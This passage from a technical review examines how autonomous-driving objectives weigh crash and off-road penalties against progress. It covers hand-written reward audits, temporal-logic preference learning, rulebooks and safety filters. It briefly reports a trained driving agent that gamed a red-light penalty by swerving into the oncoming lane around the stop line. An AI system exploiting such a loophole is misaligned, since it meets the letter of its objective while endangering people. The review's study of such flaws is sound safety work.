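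The reply is correct under certain conditions. In the example, an 8-second trajectory cannot save more than 8 seconds, which is worth 16 points. A fixed penalty of 17 points therefore ranks every off-road trajectory below every on-road one, whether the car strays 5 centimetres or half a metre. More generally, if the rest of the score lies between a minimum m and a maximum M, any penalty above M − m works like a hard constraint. The two differ only when every candidate leaves the road, because a planner with a penalty can still pick the least bad candidate, while a hard constraint rules them all out.

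When a system plans over a long drive, the danger can come well before the penalty. A car may be going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, but it keeps collecting rewards for progress because it has not hit anyone yet. Many systems also discount future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every time step until it arrives. The penalty for a collision therefore counts for less at the time when the car could still brake to avoid it.

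Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large the penalty must be to make up for this. They charge a cost C at every time step from the failure onwards and prove that the best plan never takes an action that makes failure unavoidable, provided that

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards available in one step, and H is the largest number of steps that can pass between the point of no return and the failure. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, each step lasts a tenth of a second, and H is 30, so that the car can be doomed for up to 3 seconds before it crashes. With γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.35. With γ = 0.9, it has to exceed 22.6, because a reward 3 seconds away then counts for only about 4% of its value.

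In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove a similar result. If rewards are bounded and failure follows within a fixed time once it has become unavoidable, there is a finite penalty above which the best controller avoids failure wherever it can. Raising the penalty further does not make the controller worse at its task. But the threshold can be surprisingly high. In their simulation of a satellite that earns 1 point per step for staying near a target height, a penalty of 1 was too small, and they needed 111. They add that engineers often cannot compute the threshold, because it depends on details of the system that are not known exactly.

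Both proofs assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They also concern the best possible plan, which a trained system only approximates. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough when a neural network approximates that plan. When Thomas and colleagues tested a practical version of their method on simulated walking robots, it led to far fewer failures than other methods but did not eliminate them. The proof requires using the worst case, but they found this too cautious in practice, so the practical version averages the predictions of several models instead.

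A flat penalty also requires someone to decide where it begins. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives a 3.2-second stretch of driving a flat score of −5 if the car collides or goes more than half a metre outside the drivable area. Half a metre is a reasonable allowance for measurement error, but the objective handles smaller excursions with additional deductions from the score, so the original trade-off returns on a smaller scale.

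### Penalties under uncertainty

In real driving, no planned trajectory is certain to keep the car on the road. The surface may be slippery, the cameras may give the wrong position for the kerb, or another driver may force the car to swerve. Each trajectory has some probability of ending off the road, and its expected loss is that probability times the penalty for leaving the road.

Suppose the penalty for leaving the road is 1,000 points. A slow trajectory has a 0.1% chance of doing so, and a faster one has a 0.6% chance but saves 3 seconds. The extra risk lowers the faster trajectory's expected score by 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 points, and the time saved raises it by 6, so the planner chooses it. If the engineer raises the penalty to 10,000, the planner rejects that trajectory but still accepts one that saves 3 seconds and adds a 0.05% risk. So even if a flat penalty works like a constraint when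 outcomes are certain, the planner will accept some risk of leaving the road to save time when they are uncertain.

Making the penalty for leaving the road infinite does not help if every trajectory has some chance of leaving it, because every trajectory then scores minus infinity and the objective cannot rank them. Minimising only the risk of leaving the road does not work either, because the car would stay parked.

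Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show why a penalty is a poor way to limit risk to a chosen level. A controller repeatedly chooses between a safe action worth nothing and a rewarding one that leads to failure, and its designer is willing to let it take the rewarding action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always takes the rewarding action, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two is equally good, including failing every time. They conclude that penalties alone are "ill-suited" to tasks where some risk is allowable. The switch is less abrupt in driving, because a planner usually has many options between reckless and timid, and a larger penalty will make it choose more timid ones. But the penalty still doesn't set a limit on risk, because the risk the planner takes depends on which options are available.

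Multiplying by the drivable-area term instead of adding it, as the NAVSIM score does, has the same problem. If a planner predicts a 5% chance that a trajectory will leave the drivable area, and the trajectory would otherwise score 0.90, its expected score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. This is higher than the score of a trajectory that is certain to stay on the road and scores 0.80.

A separate limit on risk, such as "less than one in a million", depends on the same uncertain estimates, as do methods such as temporal logic and safety filters. But the limit is explicit, and the car cannot exceed it to save time.

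### Why comparisons do not reveal the size of the penalty

When the penalty weighs risk against delay, setting it means deciding how much delay to accept to avoid, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the road. A person who compares two trajectories on a screen does not make that decision, because each trajectory has a fixed outcome.

The noisy-choice model can in theory recover the sizes of score differences as well as the ranking of trajectories, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. But this stops working for large differences. With β = 1, someone for whom an off-road trajectory is 10 points worse would pick it by mistake about once in 22,000 answers, and someone for whom it is 100 points worse would do so about once in 10⁴³. In a session of 20 questions, both people would almost certainly reject the off-road trajectory every time, so the algorithm could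 not tell them apart.

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much risk a person would accept. Two people may both rank a completed trip above staying at home and staying at home above a crash, yet one would accept a crash every hundred trips and the other only one in a million. To distinguish them, an algorithm would have to offer choices that involve risk, such as staying at home or taking a ride with a one-in-100,000 chance of crashing. Few passengers could make such choices reliably, and their choices would also affect people in other cars.

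### An audit of published objectives

Engineers who write objectives by hand can at least choose the size of the crash penalty. To check how well they had done this, Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning for driving. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Knox and colleagues tried to reconstruct the full objective for ten of the papers. Only one of the ten described its objective and training set-up completely, so they usually wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

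Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 objectives rewarded hints about how to drive, as the lane-centre feature does, rather than the outcomes people care about. They considered two more debatable. One objective deducted points for every lane change, and others rewarded overtaking or penalised any turn of the steering wheel. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this classification is partly subjective, and such a hint is not necessarily dangerous. Their other tests are more relevant to safety.

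In one test, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten objectives (in the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible), and the car that crashed scored higher on seven of the nine. One of the seven came from a racing video game, to which they say real-world safety standards should not apply. The other six were for simulated road traffic.

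In one of those six, the car received points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second and lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, it regained those 100 points in less than 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues calculated a score of 16,900 for driving half a kilometre and then crashing, and 0 for staying parked. The system used a discount factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, so during training a crash a few seconds ahead would have counted for even less.

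Another objective, written for a roundabout, deducted 1 point for each second that passed, 10 for a collision and 1 for straying more than 2 metres from the route. A car stuck behind an obstacle would lose 50 points by waiting until the time limit, but only 1 by leaving its lane, which ended the drive.

### The indifference point

Staying parked can also serve as a measure of how much risk an objective tolerates. If driving is safe enough, its average score is higher than that of staying parked, and if it is too dangerous, the average is lower. At some crash rate in between, the two are equal. Let p be the share of trips that succeed at this indifference point. Then

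score(parked) = p · score(success) + (1 − p) · score(crash)

Suppose a successful trip scores +10, staying parked scores 0, a crash scores −90, and the trip is 10 km long. The equation becomes 0 = 10p − 90(1 − p), so p = 0.9. There are p/(1 − p) = 9 successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself happens halfway through a trip. The distance per collision is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = (9 + 0.5) × 10 km = 95 km

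By this objective's standard, a car that crashes every 100 km is worth putting on the road.

Knox and colleagues applied the formula to the two objectives that had scored the crash below staying parked. The objective for crossing intersections with a blocked view allowed a collision every 0.11 km. The objective for driving through crowds, which deducted 1,000 points times the square of the speed plus a half, allowed one every 1.02 km. For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the overall rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine objectives allowed crashes 2,000 times as often as that.

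By those figures, the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash. To require the car to be as safe, the crash penalty in the example would have to rise from 90 points to about 2,000, and matching a sober teenager would take a penalty about 37 times larger still. A few dozen comparisons are far too few to identify penalties this large relative to the reward for arriving.

The calculations involve many assumptions about trip length, speed and time limits. Knox and colleagues invite readers to try others, though they expect the overall result to hold. The shortfall is a factor of 2,000, so modest changes to the assumptions would not matter. But Knox and colleagues examined what the objectives reward, not how the trained systems drove, and all of this was research, mostly in simulators.

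### The learner that refuses to move

The penalties may have been set so low to help the program learn. A program that learns by trial and error crashes often at first. If each crash carries a very large penalty, the program soon learns to stay still, and because it no longer drives, it never improves. If so, the low penalties shouldn't be taken as a measure of acceptable risk.

Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem. They suggest starting from a system that can already drive reasonably well, or keeping the true objective separate from the training aid. The crash penalty could begin low and rise to its true value as the driving improves. They also point out that the objection counts against any fixed low penalty, because whether a penalty makes the car too cautious depends on how well it currently drives. A value that suits the car early in training will be too low later.

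This answer is convincing in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and list a demonstration as future work. The objection is also weaker for planners that score ready-made trajectories, because they do not have to learn through crashes that driving is possible. They may still freeze if every candidate looks risky.

### Later objectives

Objectives have changed less since the audit than one might expect. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the objectives they reviewed added up their terms without giving safety priority. None strictly enforced speed limits, and those that dealt with speeding all penalised it in proportion to the excess. The only general procedure they found for checking an objective was by Knox and colleagues, and they consider it impractical to carry out by hand for a task as complex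 as driving. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), distance from the lane centre is still among the most common terms, along with collisions and speed.

The parked-car test is easy to apply to newer objectives. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated driver gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 each time it collides or leaves the road, but it may then keep driving. A driver that leaves the road once and then reaches the goal scores 0.25, which is more than the 0 it would score by never moving.

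*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 15 for leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting another vehicle. If a parked car scores 0 and the smaller rewards for speed and progress are ignored, driving scores the same as staying parked when there are two arrivals for every five collisions with vehicles. By the indifference formula, this rate is one collision every 0.9 trips.

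Low penalties are sometimes deliberate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) randomly sets the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road between 0 and 3, which gives its simulated drivers different attitudes to risk. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, do the same with a range from 0 to 1, so that the traffic includes drivers who largely ignore collisions. For testing, they set every penalty to its maximum. The penalty for driving off the road at 10 m/s was then 2 points, as much as the car gained by reaching eight waypoints spaced about 5 seconds apart.

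Sisask and colleagues also found a failure that a larger penalty would not have prevented. They inspected 110 cases in which their car broke the red-light rule of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation, but their training did not. In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the stop line. The penalty applied only to crossing the line, which covered only the lane entering the intersection, so a larger penalty would have made the detour more attractive. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes of this kind in the 19 papers they reviewed. They suspected that researchers had noticed any such loopholes during trial-and-error tuning and adjusted the objective.

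Better objectives do help. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added a more detailed measure of risk to the reward and reduced collisions in dense simulated traffic from 61.9% to 38.8% of drives. It is unclear how many of the remaining collisions were due to the objective and how many to incomplete training.

### From hand-written to learned objectives

Knox and colleagues reviewed only hand-written objectives, so their audit is not direct evidence that learned ones would fail. But it does suggest that crash penalties are hard to get right even for people who are thinking about crashes. An algorithm that learns from comparisons of comfortable, on-road driving has less information about crashes than those people had.

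Knox and colleagues recommend applying the same tests to learned objectives, which is possible because the tests use only the scores. Comparisons do not determine the overall scale of the weights or a constant added to every score, but neither affects the indifference point. The tests are still only a partial check, because there is no obvious way to judge a learned objective without already knowing the true one.

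Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a hand-written objective is only evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. A robot that meets unfamiliar terrain should therefore treat the objective as uncertain and act cautiously. The same reasoning applies to weights learned from a fixed set of scenes.

A bad objective may fail in scenes that do not look difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for situations in which a draft objective might go wrong. In one situation it found, the draft objective led the car to crash on a road with only two other vehicles. In simulated design sessions, choosing scenes this way produced better objectives than choosing them at random or choosing the ones that looked hardest.

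*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well an objective agrees with a person's preferences. The score uses preferences between distributions of trajectories. These distributions can differ in their chance of a crash, so the score could in principle test attitudes to risk that ordinary comparisons miss. But the paper warns that the score may mislead designers if the preferences people give do not reflect what they really believe.

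## Methods that keep learned preferences inside fixed rules

To address this problem, several research groups have engineers fix the rules and let people's answers influence only the choice among trajectories that obey them. The simplest place for the rules is in the score itself, provided the score is no longer a weighted sum.

### A stop sign in temporal logic

Some drivers like to roll slowly through a stop sign instead of stopping, which is illegal. A car that learned from their comparisons could pick up the habit. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, set out to prevent this. They write the traffic rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, and let the user's answers adjust only the weights inside the rule. Their stop-sign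 rule amounts to

◇□(x_stop − x ≥ 0 ∧ v = 0) ∧ □(v ≥ 0)

Here x is the car's position along the road, x_stop is the position of the sign and v is the car's speed. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". From some moment until the end of the recording, the car must stand still short of the sign, and it must never reverse. (The paper prints the position condition as x − x_stop ≥ 0, which fits a stop before the sign only if positions count down as the car approaches.)

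A trajectory's robustness is a number that measures by how much it satisfies or breaks the rule. Each basic condition has a margin. For example, a car 2 metres short of the sign has a margin of 2, and a car half a metre past it has a margin of −0.5. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive result means the trajectory obeys the rule, a negative result means it breaks the rule, and zero can mean either.

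That last case matters here because the margin for v = 0 can never be positive. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a yes/no indicator that equals plus infinity when the car is stopped and minus infinity when it is moving. The no-reversing condition needs similar treatment because its smallest margin is zero once the car has stopped. With both conditions replaced, the robustness of a lawful stop is the distance left to the sign.

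The weighted version of the logic multiplies margins by positive weights before taking each minimum or maximum. The weights can vary over time, so they can express a preference for stopping early. In the following invented example, the weights on "eventually" are either all 1, or 3 for the first 8 seconds and 1 after that.

| Trajectory | All weights 1 | Early moments weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after 6 s, 1 m short of the sign | 1 | 3 |
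| Stops after 9 s, 2 m short of the sign | 2 | 2 |
| Stops after 6 s, 0.5 m past the sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rolls through without stopping | −∞ | −∞ |

The new weights reverse the ranking of the two lawful stops, but both unlawful trajectories still score below zero, as they would with any positive weights. Multiplying a number by a positive weight doesn't change its sign. The smaller of two numbers is positive only if both are, and the larger is positive if at least one is. The sign of the final score therefore depends on the trajectory, not the weights.

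If a user says they prefer the rolling stop, no choice of weights can reproduce that answer. The algorithm searches for weights that match as many answers as possible, so it leaves that answer unmatched and fits the others.

### Eight participants and one safety test

To see whether such a restricted score could still capture people's preferences, Karagulle and colleagues simulated 100 lawful trajectories at a stop sign and 100 at a pedestrian crossing. They showed eight people aged 25 to 35 the trajectories in pairs, 50 for each scenario. For each person, their algorithm drew 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the set that best matched 35 of the answers. The researchers tested that set on the other 15 answers and repeated the procedure with ten random splits.

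They compared this with two standard methods: the noisy-choice model with a weighted sum of features, and a support vector machine, which learns to sort examples into two classes. The middle columns below give the share of test answers that each method predicted correctly. The last two columns give the share of cases in a separate safety test in which the method ranked a lawful trajectory above an unlawful one.

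| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing | Safety test, trained on lawful pairs only | Safety test, violating examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted logic | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy-choice model | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

With only eight participants, differences of one to three percentage points are weak evidence of which method predicts best. But the results show no sign that building in the rule made predictions worse.

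The safety test used one participant's answers at the stop sign. The researchers simulated unlawful trajectories and formed 100 pairs, each with one lawful and one unlawful trajectory. After training on lawful pairs alone, both standard methods chose the lawful trajectory less than half the time. Their inputs included the unweighted robustness, whose sign shows whether a trajectory is lawful, but nothing in the training pairs had taught them to use it that way. When the researchers added 50 of the mixed pairs to the training data and tested on the other 50, the noisy-choice model still chose the unlawful trajectory in 13% of cases.

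The logic-based method's 100% follows from the proof, so it would have been the same for any participant. The standard methods' results were measured, but only for one person at one simulated intersection. Even the support vector machine's perfect score on 50 pairs is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Karagulle and colleagues also note that examples of rule violations usually have to come from simulators, which may not be realistic.

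The study tested only how the methods ranked finished trajectories. Karagulle and colleagues left building the learned formula into a driving controller for later work.

### Fewer questions and better-fitting weights

Karagulle and colleagues found that even fifty pairs could overwhelm people. *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that asks fewer questions by choosing each one for its expected information gain. The method uses the noisy-choice model but replaces the weighted sum with weighted robustness. With simulated users, it needed a median of 10 questions to identify the right weights, compared with about 25 when it chose questions at random.

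The researchers then tested the algorithm on 11 people in a driving simulator with a wraparound screen, using a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 lawful trajectories for each scenario. Participants answered at most 12 questions per scenario, and the learned weights agreed with 94% of those answers. In three further questions, participants compared the trajectory ranked highest by the weights with the lowest-ranked, the middle-ranked and a random one. They agreed with the ranking in 79% of these comparisons, or 86% of those in which the algorithm was confident. Guessing would have produced 50%, so the algorithm had learned something about each person's preferences.

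The researchers added limits on acceleration and jerk to the pedestrian crossing rule because a traffic rule alone has few weights to adjust and so can express few preferences. Any reasonable drive would meet these limits.

Random sampling may also miss the best weights. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) address this in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* by taking logarithms, which turn products of weights and margins into sums, and discarding the parts of the formula that can't affect the result. A standard solver can then search for the best weights systematically.

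The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot and on Formula 1 results from Monza, but not on road driving. For drivers who finished the race, it ordered 92.9% of pairs correctly in the training years, compared with 86.7% for random sampling. On the 2025 race, which was not used in training, it ordered 81.7% correctly, compared with 82.5% for random sampling. When non-finishers were included, the figures for that race were 85.3% and 78.8%. A closer fit to past answers therefore didn't always improve predictions. The solver also had a four-hour limit, so it may not have found the best weights.

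Such a formula may be unable to express some preferences, whatever its weights. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two conditions and four trajectories that trade the margin on one condition against the margin on the other. The four trajectories have 24 possible orderings, but adjusting the weights produces only 7 of them. In all seven, preference declines in both directions from a favourite, so the formula can't represent someone who prefers both extremes to the middle. Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" makes all 24 orderings possible without changing which trajectories are lawful, although the researchers found no simple test for when this works.

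### Rulebooks

Temporal logic separates lawful trajectories from unlawful ones, but a car sometimes has to decide which rule to break. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method for making that decision, which they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company.

Each rule in a rulebook gives the car's behavior a violation score, which is zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time the car spends above the limit multiplied by its largest excess over the limit. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that the car slows down as much as it can even when it can't avoid the impact. Engineers then rank the rules by priority, though they may leave some pairs unranked.

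Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher-priority rule that y breaks more badly than x. If all the rules are ranked in a single order, the planner compares trajectories on the top rule first and moves down only to break ties. Greater comfort then cannot make up for a worse violation of a higher-priority rule.

One of their examples shows where preferences could be used. An obstacle partly blocks the lane, and the car can wait behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. The top rule is not to stay blocked, so the car cannot wait. If lane keeping ranks above clearance from obstacles, the car squeezes past, and if clearance ranks higher, it crosses the boundary. If those two rules are not ranked against each other, neither manoeuvre is better, and developers have to choose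 between them some other way.

Censi and colleagues suggest learning some priorities from data, along with details such as the minimum clearance. They argue that with safety rules at the top, the car can adapt to local habits "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data". This is true only of the dangers that the top rules measure. If local drivers habitually leave only 50 centimetres when passing cyclists, the car could learn to do the same. If the top rule counts only collisions, the car would not violate it until a collision happened.

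A strict ranking also leaves little room for preferences when outcomes are uncertain. If one trajectory has a collision risk of 10 in a million and another has 11 in a million, the planner must choose the first, however rough the ride. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the framework to uncertain outcomes. It treats weighted sums as the special case in which every rule has equal importance, so engineers can set strict priorities between some rules and allow trade-offs between others.

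Enforcing strict priorities in real time is difficult because the planner may have to solve several optimisation problems in a row, many times a second. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner from the Daimler Truck subsidiary Torc Robotics that solves a single problem instead. The planner squares each violation and multiplies it by 10⁸ for safety rules, 10⁵ for traffic rules, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. It usually finds a solution in under 30 milliseconds. This method makes every rule a soft penalty again, including the road boundary, and squaring means that small violations are barely penalised. Only physical limits, such as maximum braking, remain hard constraints.

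They tested the planner in simulation on 150 scenes from recorded traffic. It kept to the drivable surface 97.9% of the time, compared with 100% for a replay of the human driver. That is an average of 0.4 seconds off the surface in a scene of about 19 seconds. It scored 98.5% on avoiding collisions with vehicles and the human scored 98.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest lapses on safety and traffic rules occurred in the scenes where the car strayed furthest from the human's path.

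The order of the penalties mattered more than their size. With ordered penalties, the planner's average compliance across 16 safety and traffic rules was 0.04 percentage points below the human's. When the researchers gave all four groups the same moderate penalty, the gap grew to 0.91 points, and when they raised all four penalties to 10⁸, it was 1.03. The planner also records how far it relaxes each rule, so engineers can check this afterwards. In this test, it relaxed its road-edge condition in 4.9% of time steps.

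### Safety filters

A safety filter checks the planner's output and leaves its objective unchanged. The planner proposes an action, such as a steering and acceleration command, and the filter changes it only if it would lead to danger. The planner can therefore be a neural network with no readable list of weights, and the filter preserves a passenger's preferred driving style as long as it is safe.

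Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which is positive when the car is safe and negative when it is not. For the edge of the road, h can be the distance from the car to the edge. In a simple form, the filter requires

h(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now)

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, a car 1 metre from the edge may come no closer than 0.8 metres at the next step, then 0.64, then 0.51. It can approach the edge ever more slowly but never cross it. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the planner proposed.

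*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) extends this approach to roads of any shape. Steering and acceleration affect the car's position only after a delay, so the filter predicts the car's distance to the road edge using that distance's first and second time derivatives. It represents each edge as a chain of straight segments and covers the car with circles that must all stay on the road. The filter can run up to 40 times a second.

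The circles make the calculation fast but overstate the car's size. By the formula in the paper, three circles around a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide need a radius of 1.17 metres, so they extend 27 centimetres beyond the car on each side. With five circles, this falls to about 11 centimetres. On a narrow road, the filter may therefore block a manoeuvre that the car has room to make.

A condition that applies only to the next step can also take effect too late. If the car is already going too fast for a bend, there may be no steering or braking command that satisfies the condition. Backup-based filters avoid this by checking that, after the proposed action, the car could still carry out a prepared manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. If it couldn't, the filter intervenes while a safe manoeuvre is still possible.

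*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compares the two kinds of filter on ten driving policies taken from early in training, when they were still unsafe. Only the backup-based filters prevented every collision, both on the training map and on a new one. This is good evidence that a filter can make up for a badly trained planner, at least on those two maps.

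Safety filters have side effects. A backup-based filter judges a proposed action by whether the backup manoeuvre would work afterwards and ignores what the planner would actually do next. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) calls this short-sighted and says researchers have paid too little attention to it. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can make a vehicle circle endlessly or settle in the wrong place. They reduce the problem by tuning the controller and the filter together, but only for systems with simple linear dynamics.

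Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, defines safe driving in terms of who would be to blame for a crash. One of its rules sets a minimum gap behind another vehicle:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as possible, at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at rate a during its response time and then brakes at only b_min. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is about 40 metres. A passenger could ask for a larger gap but not a smaller one.

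Censi and colleagues reproduce the model's treatment of blame in a rulebook by ranking the rule against collisions that are the car's fault above the rule against collisions that others cause. If the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, it hits the obstacle, because it would be at fault for hitting the vehicle. But if no rule that measures harm ranks above the rule on fault, the car will accept a severe collision that isn't its fault to avoid a minor one that is.

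### Learning the rules from demonstrations

In all the methods described so far, experts write the rules. Another approach is to infer the rules from what drivers avoid. Suppose the drivers in the data clearly want to save time but never cut across a verge, even though doing so would be faster. The verge is then probably off limits.

The noisy-choice model gives a measure of how strongly recorded drives support a proposed constraint. If the constraint removes trajectories that made up a share q of the total probability, and no recorded drive is among them, each recorded drive becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely. For example, if drivers with the learned preferences would cut across the verge 20% of the time when allowed to, forbidding it makes each recorded drive 1.25 times as likely. Over 20 independent drives, the combined likelihood increases by a factor of about 87, which is strong evidence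 for the constraint.

This gets round part of the problem with learning a penalty for leaving the road, because a hard constraint has no size to learn.

A rule is hard to distinguish from a preference that all the recorded drivers share. If they are all cautious, a narrow but lawful gap in traffic will look just as forbidden as the verge. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method that sorts demonstrations into groups with different preferences and accepts a constraint only if it makes the recorded behaviour more likely in every group. If hurried drivers take the gap and cautious ones don't, the method treats the difference as a preference, but it treats the verge as forbidden if both groups keep off it.

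A rule inferred this way describes what drivers do, which may not match the law. If most drivers exceed the speed limit by 10 km/h, the limit can't be inferred from their drives. The algorithm can also make the opposite error and forbid something harmless. If the model expects drivers to visit a place but none happened to, forbidding that place makes the data more likely, even if the place is harmless. The algorithm therefore needs a threshold for how much evidence it requires before adding a rule.

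Hard constraints are also sensitive to exceptions. If one driver in the data crosses a line to get round a fallen branch, the model rules out a strict ban on crossing. *DRIVE* (2025) instead learns soft constraints from expert driving. These can tolerate an occasional exception but bring back the trade-offs of a weighted objective. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) directly addresses the lack of unsafe examples, but its experiments use a simulated quadcopter and a swimming robot, not cars.

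### When the car should cross a line

Fixed rules can be too strict. Censi and colleagues describe a car that is going too fast to stop before it hits an obstacle, with a double solid line to one side and no oncoming traffic. Crossing the line is clearly better than crashing.

A rulebook handles this easily because avoiding a collision ranks above keeping to the lane. But a ranking can permit too much. If the rule against staying blocked ranks above lane keeping, as in the example of the obstacle in the lane, the car could also cross the line to overtake a queue at a red light, unless another rule prevents it. The right order can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing driving systems against ranked rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above the rule against driving into oncoming traffic.

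In temporal logic, engineers have to write each exception into the formula, such as allowing the car to cross the line only if its lane is blocked and the other lane is clear. The guarantee then covers the exceptions they anticipated, but no others. A filter that treats the lane marking as the edge of the road would keep the car in its lane and let it hit the obstacle. Putting the filter's boundary at the edge of the paved surface avoids this, but another part of the system then has to enforce the lane rule.

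### When every trajectory breaks a rule

Sometimes no available trajectory is lawful. If a pedestrian steps out and the car can't stop in time, a planner with only hard constraints has no trajectory it can choose. Some systems then switch to a prepared response. Hajieghrary and colleagues, for example, use gentle braking when their planner fails to find a solution. This happened in 0.58% of planning steps, though the solver can fail even when a solution exists.

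Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks to handle situations where no trajectory satisfies every rule. Rulebooks use no concept of infeasibility, so the planner always picks the least bad trajectory, using the same ranking as in ordinary driving.

Weighted temporal logic can also rank unlawful trajectories, because some have a less negative robustness than others, but the learned weights can then have a perverse effect. For example, a rule might require the car to stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian and below a speed limit. A lawful trajectory's score is the smaller of the two weighted margins, so a small weight on distance makes distance determine the score more often. A passenger who cares most about keeping away from pedestrians will therefore tend to get a small weight on distance, such as 0.2, and a larger one on speed, such as 1.

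If the car can't obey both conditions, coming 1 metre too close scores −0.2, while driving 1 m/s too fast scores −1. The car would therefore come too close to the pedestrian rather than speed, which is the opposite of what the passenger's answers suggested. This reversal follows from the formula, but the experiments could not have revealed it because participants compared only lawful trajectories. Engineers could avoid it by switching to fixed weights or a rulebook whenever every candidate trajectory is unlawful.

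### When the car misjudges the road

All these guarantees apply to the road as the car represents it. The boundary in Xu and colleagues' filter comes from a map or the car's sensors. If that boundary is off by half a metre, the filter will keep the car inside the wrong boundary. Hajieghrary and colleagues' simulator gave their planner the exact positions of everything around it, so their results don't reflect such errors.

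A safety margin can compensate for small measurement errors. If a rule involves only distances, and every measured distance is accurate to within 30 centimetres, the unweighted robustness is too, because taking minima and maxima doesn't enlarge errors. A planner that accepts only trajectories with an unweighted robustness above 30 centimetres would therefore obey the rule despite these errors.

The weighted score gives no such protection, because with a large weight a trajectory can score high even when it barely satisfies a rule. In Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues' simulator study, one participant's learned weights ranked a trajectory fourth out of 17, even though a little random noise made it break the rule. The researchers present this as a strength, since the method then moves the noisy version to the bottom of the ranking, but it can do so only if the car's measurements show the violation.

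A margin offers no protection against something the car fails to detect. The pedestrian rule in Karagulle and colleagues' first study applies only while a yes/no signal indicates that someone is crossing. If the sensors miss the pedestrian, the signal stays at "no", and driving straight over the crossing counts as lawful.

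## What experiments with drivers and passengers show about their preferences

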